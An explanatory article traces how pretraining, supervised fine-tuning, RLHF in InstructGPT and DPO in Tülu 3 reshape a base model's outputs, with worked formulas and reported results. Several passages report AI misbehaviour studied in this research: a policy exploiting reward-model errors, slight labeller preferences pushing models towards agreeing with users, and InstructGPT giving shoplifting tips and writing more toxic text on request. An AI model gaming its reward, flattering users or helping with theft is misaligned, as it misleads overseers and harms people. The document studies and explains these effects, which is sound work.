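# From text completion to chatbot: how preference optimisation reshapes a base language model's outputs

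## What a base model does with a question

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on one. Developers first train the model on a single task, predicting what comes next in a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. The training task does not label any text as a user's question or as the reply to one.

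Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further on example conversations and on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Training on these judgements is called preference optimisation. People often credit or blame it for how chatbots sound, how readily they agree with users and what they refuse to do. How much of this it explains depends on what the base model could already do.

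### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list is usually built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili that has a list of 65,029 tokens, and compares it with lists of 32,000 to 125,696 tokens.

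Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To produce text, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. It can take the most probable token every time or sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the conversion. Values below 1 concentrate the probability on the most probable tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. With sampling, the same prompt can produce quite different texts on different runs.

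Pretraining adjusts the model to lower a number, the loss. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every position t. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the total equals the negative log-probability of the whole text. Whether the text is true, useful or polite does not enter the formula.

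The prompt "What is the capital of France?" appears on the web in several kinds of document. In a quiz, the next line is probably "What is the capital of Spain?" On a forum, it may be a username, a date and somebody asking whether this is homework. In study notes, it may be "The capital of France is Paris." Suppose, with invented numbers, that quizzes account for 40 per cent of the occurrences, forum threads for 35 and plain answers for 25. Counting only the choice among these three, the model's average loss is lowest, at 1.08, when its probabilities match those proportions. A model that gave the plain answer a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each would make a far better chatbot, but its average loss would be 3.46, which makes it the worse model by the standard of pretraining.

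Once a quiz is under way, a base model is likely to continue it. After two or three questions of the same form, the words "What is the capital of" are close to certain at the start of the next line, so each repetition barely lowers the probability of the whole text. Consistent with this, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, a study of how little training it takes to make a model follow instructions, notes that the pretrained model largely generates more questions or formatting tokens.

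### Drawing out a reply with a transcript

Small changes to the prompt shift these odds. Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, gives the example of a prompt that ends "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". This pattern is common in text, so a base model may well answer "Paris" just by continuing it.

The same idea extends to whole conversations. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, describes how he used it with early OpenAI models. A prompt with only a request labelled "User:" and an empty line labelled "Bot:" did not work well. So he added a short paragraph before the request, which was for a synonym of "bright". The paragraph introduced the text as a transcript of a conversation between a human and a very intelligent bot that "always answers the human's questions with a useful reply".

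We can see why this works if we treat the model's prediction as a weighted average over the kinds of document that might contain the prompt. The bare question about France leaves a good deal of probability on quizzes and forums. The introductory paragraph removes nearly all of it, because hardly any quiz begins that way. In a transcript of a helpful bot, the most probable next text is a helpful reply. The developer hasn't trained the model, so its parameters and its distribution for every other prompt are unchanged.

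The method has limits. Thomas found that it failed with earlier OpenAI models but worked with later ones. A transcript also does not end after one reply, so the most probable continuation includes the user's next question, the bot's answer to that, and so on. Developers therefore have the software cut the text as soon as the label "User:" appears. Precise instructions are harder still. Raschka contrasts the question about France with a request for a one-field JSON object (a small piece of structured data) with an exact key and no further text. A plausible-looking reply can fail here, because a stray word will break the program that receives it. The pretraining loss never specifically rewarded obeying every constraint in a request.

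The voice of the reply also depends on the text that precedes it. The preamble describes an intelligent bot, but a different preamble would produce a rude or ignorant one just as readily. If the bot in the transcript has already made a foolish mistake, a second mistake becomes more likely.

### Fine-tuning on example conversations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reply as an assistant by default, so users no longer need to write the preamble. The developer collects example conversations with suitable replies and continues training the base model on them with the same next-token loss. The loss usually counts only the reply tokens, so the model sees the instructions as context but isn't trained to write them. Li and colleagues gathered more than ten million pairs of instructions and responses in Chinese and English, then filtered them down to fewer than 100,000.

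Fine-tuning on surprisingly narrow examples can get a base model to follow instructions to some extent. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* includes experiments on models fine-tuned on a single task. In head-to-head comparisons with a model that had ordinary instruction tuning, these models won substantially more often than the base models did, although their replies were not especially good. The base model must therefore already be close to producing much of the behaviour that SFT brings out.

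Every example uses a chat template, a fixed layout for conversations that the software also applies after training. Each turn consists of an opening marker, a label for the speaker, the message and a closing marker. The markers are usually special tokens, which are entries in the token list that do not occur in ordinary text. The closing marker solves the stopping problem because the model learns to produce it at the end of a reply, and the software stops there.

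An experiment at the Allen Institute for AI showed that the markers can greatly affect a model's output. *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's account of its open models, compares versions of the same conversation data, with and without special tokens, in a late stage of pretraining. With the special tokens, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same template in ordinary characters, it was 46.02. The model could still do the arithmetic, but it kept emitting the markers during tests, and most of the drop came from scoring software that could no longer find the answers. The team removed the template, separated the messages with blank lines, and left the special tokens for SFT.

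SFT cannot teach a model to rank replies, because its loss never compares the quality of two replies. Suppose the example reply to the question about France is "Paris." Training raises the probability of that reply and, because probabilities add up to one, lowers the combined probability of all others. The loss makes no distinction between "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon", since neither is the target. If the examples contain both the short correct reply and the long one, the model learns the proportions in which they occur. Developers can remove bad examples before training, as Li and colleagues did, but this only changes what the model learns to imitate.

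Having a single reference response hardly matters for a question with one short answer, but it matters a good deal for an essay or a piece of advice, where that response "is rarely the unique optimum", as Li and colleagues put it. They followed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with training on preference pairs, which are two replies to the same prompt with the better one labelled. On their own three-point scale, the score for writing rose from 2.469 to 2.593 and the score for open-ended questions from 2.695 to 2.735, while the score for knowledge fell from 2.218 to 2.123. This is the pattern their argument predicts, but the test had only about 300 prompts, and the smaller differences could easily be noise.

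Researchers also need a measure of how far any such training has moved a model. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two models that give a text y the probabilities p(y) and q(y), it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

with the sum over all possible texts. In words: draw texts from the first model, ask how many times more probable the first model makes each one than the second does, and average the logarithm of the answer. The result is zero if the two models agree everywhere and positive if they do not.

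The divergence between two models depends on the order in which they are compared. With the invented numbers above, the divergence of the chatbot from the base model is 1.27. The divergence of the base model from the chatbot is 2.38, which equals the chatbot's extra pretraining loss (3.46 minus 1.08). In preference optimisation, developers commonly add a penalty for the divergence of the model in training from a frozen copy of its starting point. This heavily penalises replies that the starting model would almost never have produced.

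### Base models that have already seen conversations

The base models described so far are trained on ordinary text, but developers now often mix instructions, model answers and chat transcripts into the later part of pretraining and still release the result as a "base" model. The name is defensible because the training task is still next-token prediction, but some of the text is the kind of data previously used for fine-tuning.

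Olmo 3 is the best documented case. After its main pretraining run, the base model goes through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected text. About 1.1 per cent of that comes from the SFT conversations of Tülu 3, an earlier chat model from the same institute, and 5 per cent from Flan, a large collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. Roughly 8 per cent more is worked reasoning from other language models. When the team left all of this out of a trial mix, the average score on its tests of base models fell from 50.7 to 48.8. Chat data also influenced the selection of ordinary web text before midtraining, because the classifier that graded web pages for quality was trained partly on UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, as examples of good text.

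NVIDIA has included instruction data in pretraining through several generations of its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) all list general, scientific and coding varieties of synthetic "SFT-style" data in their pretraining mix. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a second pretraining phase of 4 trillion tokens with more instruction-formatted data than the first, but reserves the chat template for SFT. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model family, describes midtraining on a large new collection of instructions and responses that includes dialogue. *FineInstructions* (2026) converts the documents of a pretraining corpus into instruction–answer pairs and pretrains 1.8-billion-parameter models on those pairs, so the models are never trained simply to continue documents.

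Including instructions in the training data can have a large effect on test scores. Li and colleagues took one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) and trained it further in two separate runs, which differed only in whether 7 per cent of the data consisted of instructions.

| Continued pretraining | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 43.75 | 12.81 |
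| With 7% instruction data | 51.21 | 28.89 |

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a larger model. Replacing 5 per cent of the data in a 100-billion-token training run with SFT-style reasoning exercises raised the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, from 44.24 to 56.36. Its MMLU score barely changed (72.67 to 72.98).

NVIDIA's team attributes its result to better reasoning, while Li and colleagues ask whether instruction data merely makes a model look like a "top student". They released a version of their model trained without such data so that others could judge. Scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because a model would do better on an exam whether it had learned to reason through the questions or had learned the patterns exam questions follow. NVIDIA's model improved sharply on one exam but hardly at all on an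 easier, related one, which is at least evidence against a general gain in knowledge.

The main risk in comparing a model before and after tuning is underestimating what tuning does. If the base model already replies like an assistant, it will differ little from the chatbot, and one could conclude that fine-tuning and preference optimisation change little when pretraining had already taught the model some of the same behaviour. Outsiders cannot always check whether this has happened. Li and colleagues remark that public reports rarely state whether pretraining included instruction data, and Arcee AI, the American developer of *Trinity Large*, claims that most "base" releases have some of it "baked in".

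Arcee AI released an extra checkpoint of its 400-billion-parameter model, saved after 10 trillion tokens. The model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, describes it as free of instruction data, instruction formatting and preference optimisation. This is about as close to a plain base model as a recent system of that size comes, but it is not a perfect control. The regular base model from the same run had instruction data, 7 trillion more tokens and a gradually lowered learning rate (the size of each training step), so a difference between the two could come from any of these. More than 8 trillion of the full run's 17 trillion tokens were synthetic, largely rephrasings by language models. Some of that text almost certainly falls within the first 10 trillion, so even this checkpoint learned partly from prose that other models wrote.

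## How InstructGPT was trained on human rankings

One of OpenAI's test prompts for GPT-3, its base model from 2020, contained a definition of "serendipity" and an instruction to use the word in a sentence. GPT-3 continued the prompt as if it were a worksheet, writing three more definitions, each followed by the same instruction. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow such instructions. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT wrote a sentence about a woman called Lori who stumbles on a good job.

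Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies written by people, trained a separate model to predict which replies people would prefer, and used that model's scores to train the language model further. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The method was used outside chatbots before InstructGPT. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Collecting 5,000 labels took about five hours of work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text. They needed only 5,000 comparisons to change the style of a continuation, but models trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries copied whole sentences from the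 source. Labellers liked these summaries, possibly because they were judging by simple rules of thumb. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) developed a procedure for summaries that InstructGPT later extended to almost anything OpenAI's customers might type.

### Who the labellers were and what OpenAI asked of them

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To select them, the researchers had candidates rank replies, flag sensitive text and write replies to delicate prompts. They looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the writing. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino (22 per cent), Bangladeshi (22 per cent) and American (17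 per cent).

OpenAI told its labellers that replies should be helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For borderline cases in those evaluations, OpenAI told them to ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant".

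Because training prioritised helpfulness, InstructGPT gave practical tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Ouyang and colleagues left training the model to refuse such requests for later work, partly because it might also learn to refuse innocent ones. They state that the model learned the preferences of the labellers and of the researchers who wrote the labellers' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

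### Three sets of prompts

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. OpenAI displayed a notice there that it might use their prompts for training. The researchers kept at most 200 prompts per customer and removed personal details from the training set. Over 96 per cent of the data was in English. 45.6 per cent of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4 per cent were open questions and 11.2 per cent asked for brainstorming.

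Users of plain GPT-3 rarely wrote instructions, so labellers wrote the earliest prompts themselves. OpenAI trained a first model on the labellers' replies and put it on the Playground, where customers supplied their own instructions. The final training data consisted of three sets.

| Dataset | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Human work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 11,295 | 1,430 | Write a reply |
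| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rank 4 to 9 replies |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | None |

The written replies were short, with a median of 18 tokens for labellers' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. The team trained the SFT models on this set for 16 passes. The next-token loss on held-out replies began to rise after the first pass, but human ratings kept improving with more passes. Since the loss was no longer a good guide to what people liked, the team chose its final SFT models by their reward model scores.

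### Turning rankings into a score

For each prompt in the reward-model set, a labeller ranked four to nine replies, mostly from SFT models. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four replies give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The team dropped tied pairs.

Comparisons suit this kind of material because, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out, a rater may be sure which of two answers is better without knowing whether it deserves 7.3 or 8.1. Training still needs a number for each reply, however. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each reply a hidden score r, the reward, and assumes that

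P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If two replies have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent for a lead of 2 and 95 per cent for a lead of 3. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller will choose A. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that Christiano and colleagues had already relied on this assumption.

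The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. Instead of a score for every possible next token, it outputs a single number for a prompt and a complete reply. Training lowers the loss

loss = −log σ(r(preferred reply) − r(rejected reply))

averaged over all pairs. If the model puts the preferred reply ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13. With equal scores it is 0.69, and with the preferred reply behind by 2 it is 2.13. OpenAI used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for language models of every size, since training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. It also processed all the pairs from one prompt together. When the team shuffled them into a single large dataset, the same replies came up again and again, and the reward model overfitted within one pass.

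The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every reply to a given prompt doesn't change the result. The score therefore indicates only whether a reply is better than other replies to the same prompt, not whether it is good. By convention, OpenAI set zero at the average score of the replies its labellers wrote themselves.

A single scale also hides disagreement. If 60 per cent of labellers prefer A, the Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 0.41, whether everybody finds the choice close or two groups have strong opposite preferences. Labellers often disagreed. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so the data rarely shows which ones people would disagree on.

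Still, the rankings had enough in common for a model to learn from. In a test that split the labellers into five groups, reward models trained on four groups predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4 per cent accuracy and the fifth group's with 69.6 per cent. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

The last step trains the language model, called the policy here, to write replies with high rewards. OpenAI used the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. The policy writes a reply to each prompt in a batch of 512, and the reward model scores the finished replies. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score at each point in a reply. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers that of tokens that led to a worse one.

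Estimates from a few hundred samples are noisy, so PPO discourages large steps. Once a token's probability has moved about 20 per cent in the favoured direction since the start of the batch, moving it further no longer improves the objective. The process then repeats with new prompts. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 replies to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt.

No person wrote or read these replies during training. Unlike SFT, the procedure can favour a correct reply over a wrong one even if neither is a human-written example, as long as the reward model scores the correct one higher.

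A policy that only maximised the reward would also exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model learned from a limited sample of replies, and it may give a high score to some strange text that no labeller ever saw. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, which served as the reference model. Leaving aside a term that comes up below with the benchmark results, the objective is

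expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL is the divergence defined in the previous section and β sets the weight of the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. OpenAI used β = 0.02. In its trials, labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty at all and to models trained with β = 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

### The best policy is a reweighted reference model

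We can work out exactly which policy maximises this objective. Take one prompt, and write π(y) for the policy's probability of a reply y and π_ref(y) for the reference model's. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

with both sums over all possible replies. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total so that the results add up to one:

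π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log [π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits this result to Peters and Schaal (2007) and Go and colleagues (2023). The result is also the starting point for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

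An invented example shows what the formula does. Suppose the prompt is again "What is the capital of France?" and the reference model still has much of the base model's tendency to continue quizzes. The table shows the probabilities it gives to three continuations, which the reward model scores at −1, 1 and 2.

| Continuation | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
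| Another quiz question | −1 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| "Paris." | 1 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| A full, friendly sentence | 2 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

For β = 1, the three products are 0.60 × e⁻¹ = 0.22, 0.30 × e¹ = 0.82 and 0.10 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.78, gives the column in the table. The friendly sentence has the highest reward, but "Paris." remains slightly more probable because the reference model was three times as likely to write it. Halving β squares the exponential factors, which makes the friendly sentence much more probable than "Paris."

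The penalty also explains why the optimum doesn't put all its probability on the best reply. At β = 1, a policy that always wrote the friendly sentence would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.10) = 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The unchanged reference model does better, at −0.10, and the optimum scores 0.57.

All three continuations were available before the training, which changed only their probabilities. In general, a reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, and a rare reply needs a large advantage in reward to become common. Suppose the reference model would answer with a rhyming couplet once in a million times, and the couplet has a reward of 3, higher than any other reply. At β = 1, the optimal policy would write it about once in 88,000 times. On this account, preference optimisation mainly selects among things the model could already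 say, and pretraining and SFT determine what it can say.

How far this applies to a real system depends on β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the factor exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that a labeller prefers A to B. At β = 1, the optimum therefore multiplies the reference model's odds between two replies by the labellers' odds. At OpenAI's setting of 0.02, it multiplies them by the labellers' odds raised to the fiftieth power. If labellers prefer one kind of reply 55 per cent of the time, the factor is about 23,000. A slight preference for longer answers, or for answers that agree with the user, would therefore be enough to make such answers dominate. The rhyming couplet would also win, because its reward is 1 higher than the friendly sentence's, which gives a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

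InstructGPT's training can't have followed the formula to that extreme. PPO learns only from replies that the policy generates, and with about eight attempts per prompt, a one-in-a-million reply would almost certainly never come up. Zhao makes the related point that a language model gives nearly every text some probability, but the probability of a whole reply can be extremely small, so the formula is best read as an idealised account of what the objective rewards. Real training also changes parameters that all replies share. Raising the probability of a friendly sentence about France can make friendly sentences more likely elsewhere, even in contexts where the reward model never scored one.

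### What labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data had not been in the training set. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time (±3 points). GPT-3 did better with a preamble of the kind described in the previous section. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a good preamble and kept the one the reward model scored highest, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT in 71 per cent of comparisons with GPT-3 using that preamble.

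These results fit the idea of reweighting, since a preamble recovers part of the difference without adding any knowledge. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the large GPT-3, evidently because it did what they had asked, even though it was less capable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the plausible ending to a description, it scored 55.2 per cent, while the large GPT-3 scored 78.1.

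SFT accounts for some of the improvement. Ouyang and colleagues compared each model with their largest SFT model, which InstructGPT beat 73.4 per cent of the time. This is the closest the paper comes to measuring what preference optimisation adds, but it probably overstates the method's effect. The SFT data consisted mostly of prompts written by labellers, while the reward model and PPO learned mostly from customers' prompts, which the test also used. Some of the advantage may have come from having more data like the test prompts. A cleaner comparison would have trained the SFT model on thousands more labeller-written replies to customers' prompts.

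The type of example mattered too. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two similar collections of academic tasks, Flan and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the Flan version 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 version 79 per cent of the time. Classification and question answering, which feature heavily in such collections, made up only about 18 per cent of what customers used the models for.

OpenAI checked whether the model had merely learned the tastes of its 40 judges by using the separate group of labellers, who had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the judges did. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, so we can't infer much from this result about the wider public.

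Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their labelling instructions had led InstructGPT to hedge its answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, from the density of the ball to the distance, before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. The researchers had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, so the labellers may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

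### Truthfulness and toxicity

On tasks where the reply should use only the information supplied, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they call the improvement "small but significant". An automatic grader showed a much larger gain, rating 68.9 per cent of InstructGPT's answers truthful and informative, compared with 25.1 per cent for the largest GPT-3. In their acknowledgements, they thank two of the test's creators for pointing out that the automatic measure overstated the gains. The human ratings are more reliable here, and by those the smallest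 InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size.

The toxicity results depended on the instruction. The researchers gave the models sentence openings, many of them offensive, and used software to score the continuations from 0 to 1.

| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
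| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Training made InstructGPT less toxic when it was asked to be respectful and considerably more toxic when it was asked to be offensive, but made no real difference to toxicity without an instruction. The model had become better at following both kinds of instruction, as one would expect when labellers put helpfulness first. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

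### Losses on standard benchmarks

Tuning also made the model worse at some tasks. The next table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples. "PPO" is the model trained with only the reward and the KL penalty. The last column is the final InstructGPT, which includes OpenAI's remedy for the decline.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
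|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an "alignment tax". They tried to reduce it in the smallest model by strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to replies to customers' prompts, so it does not directly discourage changes in how the model handles other kinds of text.

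Continuing some of the original pretraining worked better. Alongside each PPO update, the team made an update on ordinary text from GPT-3's training data, with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. This adds the log-probability of pretraining text to the objective, with a weight of 27.8. The training used eight pretraining examples for every reply the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. Most of the performance losses shrank or disappeared, and labellers liked the replies about as much as before.

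The repair was less complete when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP, the SFT model 15.79, the PPO model 13.08 and InstructGPT 15.23. Nearly all of the loss was already present after SFT, so preference optimisation can't be the main cause. Part of the loss may come from format, because the score depends on how closely the words of a reply match a short reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses points.

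Mixing updates on pretraining text into the tuning can also bring back behaviour that the tuning was meant to remove. On TruthfulQA, the automatic grader rated 75.2 per cent of the largest PPO model's answers as both truthful and informative without these updates, and 68.9 per cent with them. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering toxic content out of the pretraining text first.

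## How Tülu 3 learned directly from preference pairs

OpenAI described how it trained InstructGPT but kept the model and most of the data private, and other developers did much the same. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tülu 3* that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its tuning data as of November 2024. Their team at the Allen Institute for AI released its data, its code and a checkpoint after each stage of tuning, so outsiders can see what preference optimisation added to the finished chatbot.

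Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Meta did not publish the pretraining data, so the open part of the recipe begins with SFT. The table shows the three stages for the smallest model. GPU-hours are the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they ran.

| Stage | Data | Source of the training signal | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
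| SFT | 939,344 prompts with replies | Replies by people and by other models | 192 |
| DPO | 271,409 preference pairs | Mostly ratings by GPT-4o | 80 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,946 prompts | Programs that check the answer | 520 |

For SFT, the team kept existing replies written by people or by leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and used GPT-4o to write most of the missing ones. Tülu 3 had therefore learned to imitate a finished chatbot before any preference optimisation.

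### Where the pairs came from

For most prompts, the researchers picked four models at random from a pool of models of different sizes and from different developers, and had each write a reply. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The reply with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and the team drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. In some of the pairs, one reply came from Tülu 3's own SFT model.

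About 20,000 pairs needed no rating. Their prompts contained precise constraints, such as a set number of paragraphs. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, and its answer to the looser prompt became the rejected reply to the original prompt.

No person compared replies in this procedure. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had used AI labels for harmlessness in 2022, but here GPT-4o rated replies on everything from poetry to programming. People still wrote the rating instructions and chose the prompts. Human preferences also indirectly influenced the ratings, because OpenAI had tuned GPT-4o on human judgements.

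The choice of judge made little difference to the results. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained on each set of labels. Average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. This suggests a developer could use a cheaper judge, but the scores don't measure how often any of the judges agreed with people.

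### From the optimal policy to a loss

InstructGPT's training needed a separate reward model and then reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. They started from the link between the reward and the optimal policy that the previous section derived:

r(y) = β log [π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

On its own this is of little use, because Z is a sum over every possible reply and nobody can compute it for a real model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for all replies to a given prompt, so it cancels:

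P(A beats B) = σ( β log [π\*(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log [π\*(B) / π_ref(B)] )

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. We can therefore treat β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] as the policy's implicit reward for a reply and train it with the same loss as a reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

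We can check this with the France example from the previous section. At β = 1, the optimal policy raised the probability of the friendly sentence from 0.10 to 0.416 and that of "Paris." from 0.30 to 0.459. The difference in implicit reward is log(0.416/0.10) − log(0.459/0.30) = 1.43 − 0.43 = 1, which matches the difference between the rewards of 2 and 1 used in the example.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by β times σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of preferred). At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the σ term is 0.5 for all pairs. The term is 0.12 when the preferred reply is ahead by 2 and 0.88 when it is behind by 2, so the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the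 model could degenerate without this weighting.

Training this way doesn't require the policy to generate new text. The Tülu team also computed the reference model's log-probabilities once in advance, so a second model didn't have to stay in memory.

Lambert and colleagues used a variant that divides each log ratio by the length of the reply in tokens. Both human and AI judges tend to favour long replies, and the division is meant to counter this. The division also changes the scale of β. For a reply of 250 tokens, their setting of 5 comes to 5/250, or 0.02, the same as OpenAI's setting.

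The derivation depends on the Bradley–Terry model describing the labels fairly well. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the model holds if the judge perceives each reply's reward with a random error that follows a Gumbel distribution, then picks the reply whose reward seems higher. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO and RLHF may lead to very different policies if the labels don't behave like this.

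### What the loss leaves open

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies have changed relative to each other. Suppose every pair for the France prompt compares the friendly sentence with "Paris." If we divide both replies' probabilities under the optimal policy by ten, the friendly sentence falls to 0.042 and "Paris." to 0.046. Their ratio hasn't changed, so the loss is just as low as before. Yet both replies are less probable than in the reference model, and the remaining 0.91 has gone to another quiz question, the continuation with the lowest reward.

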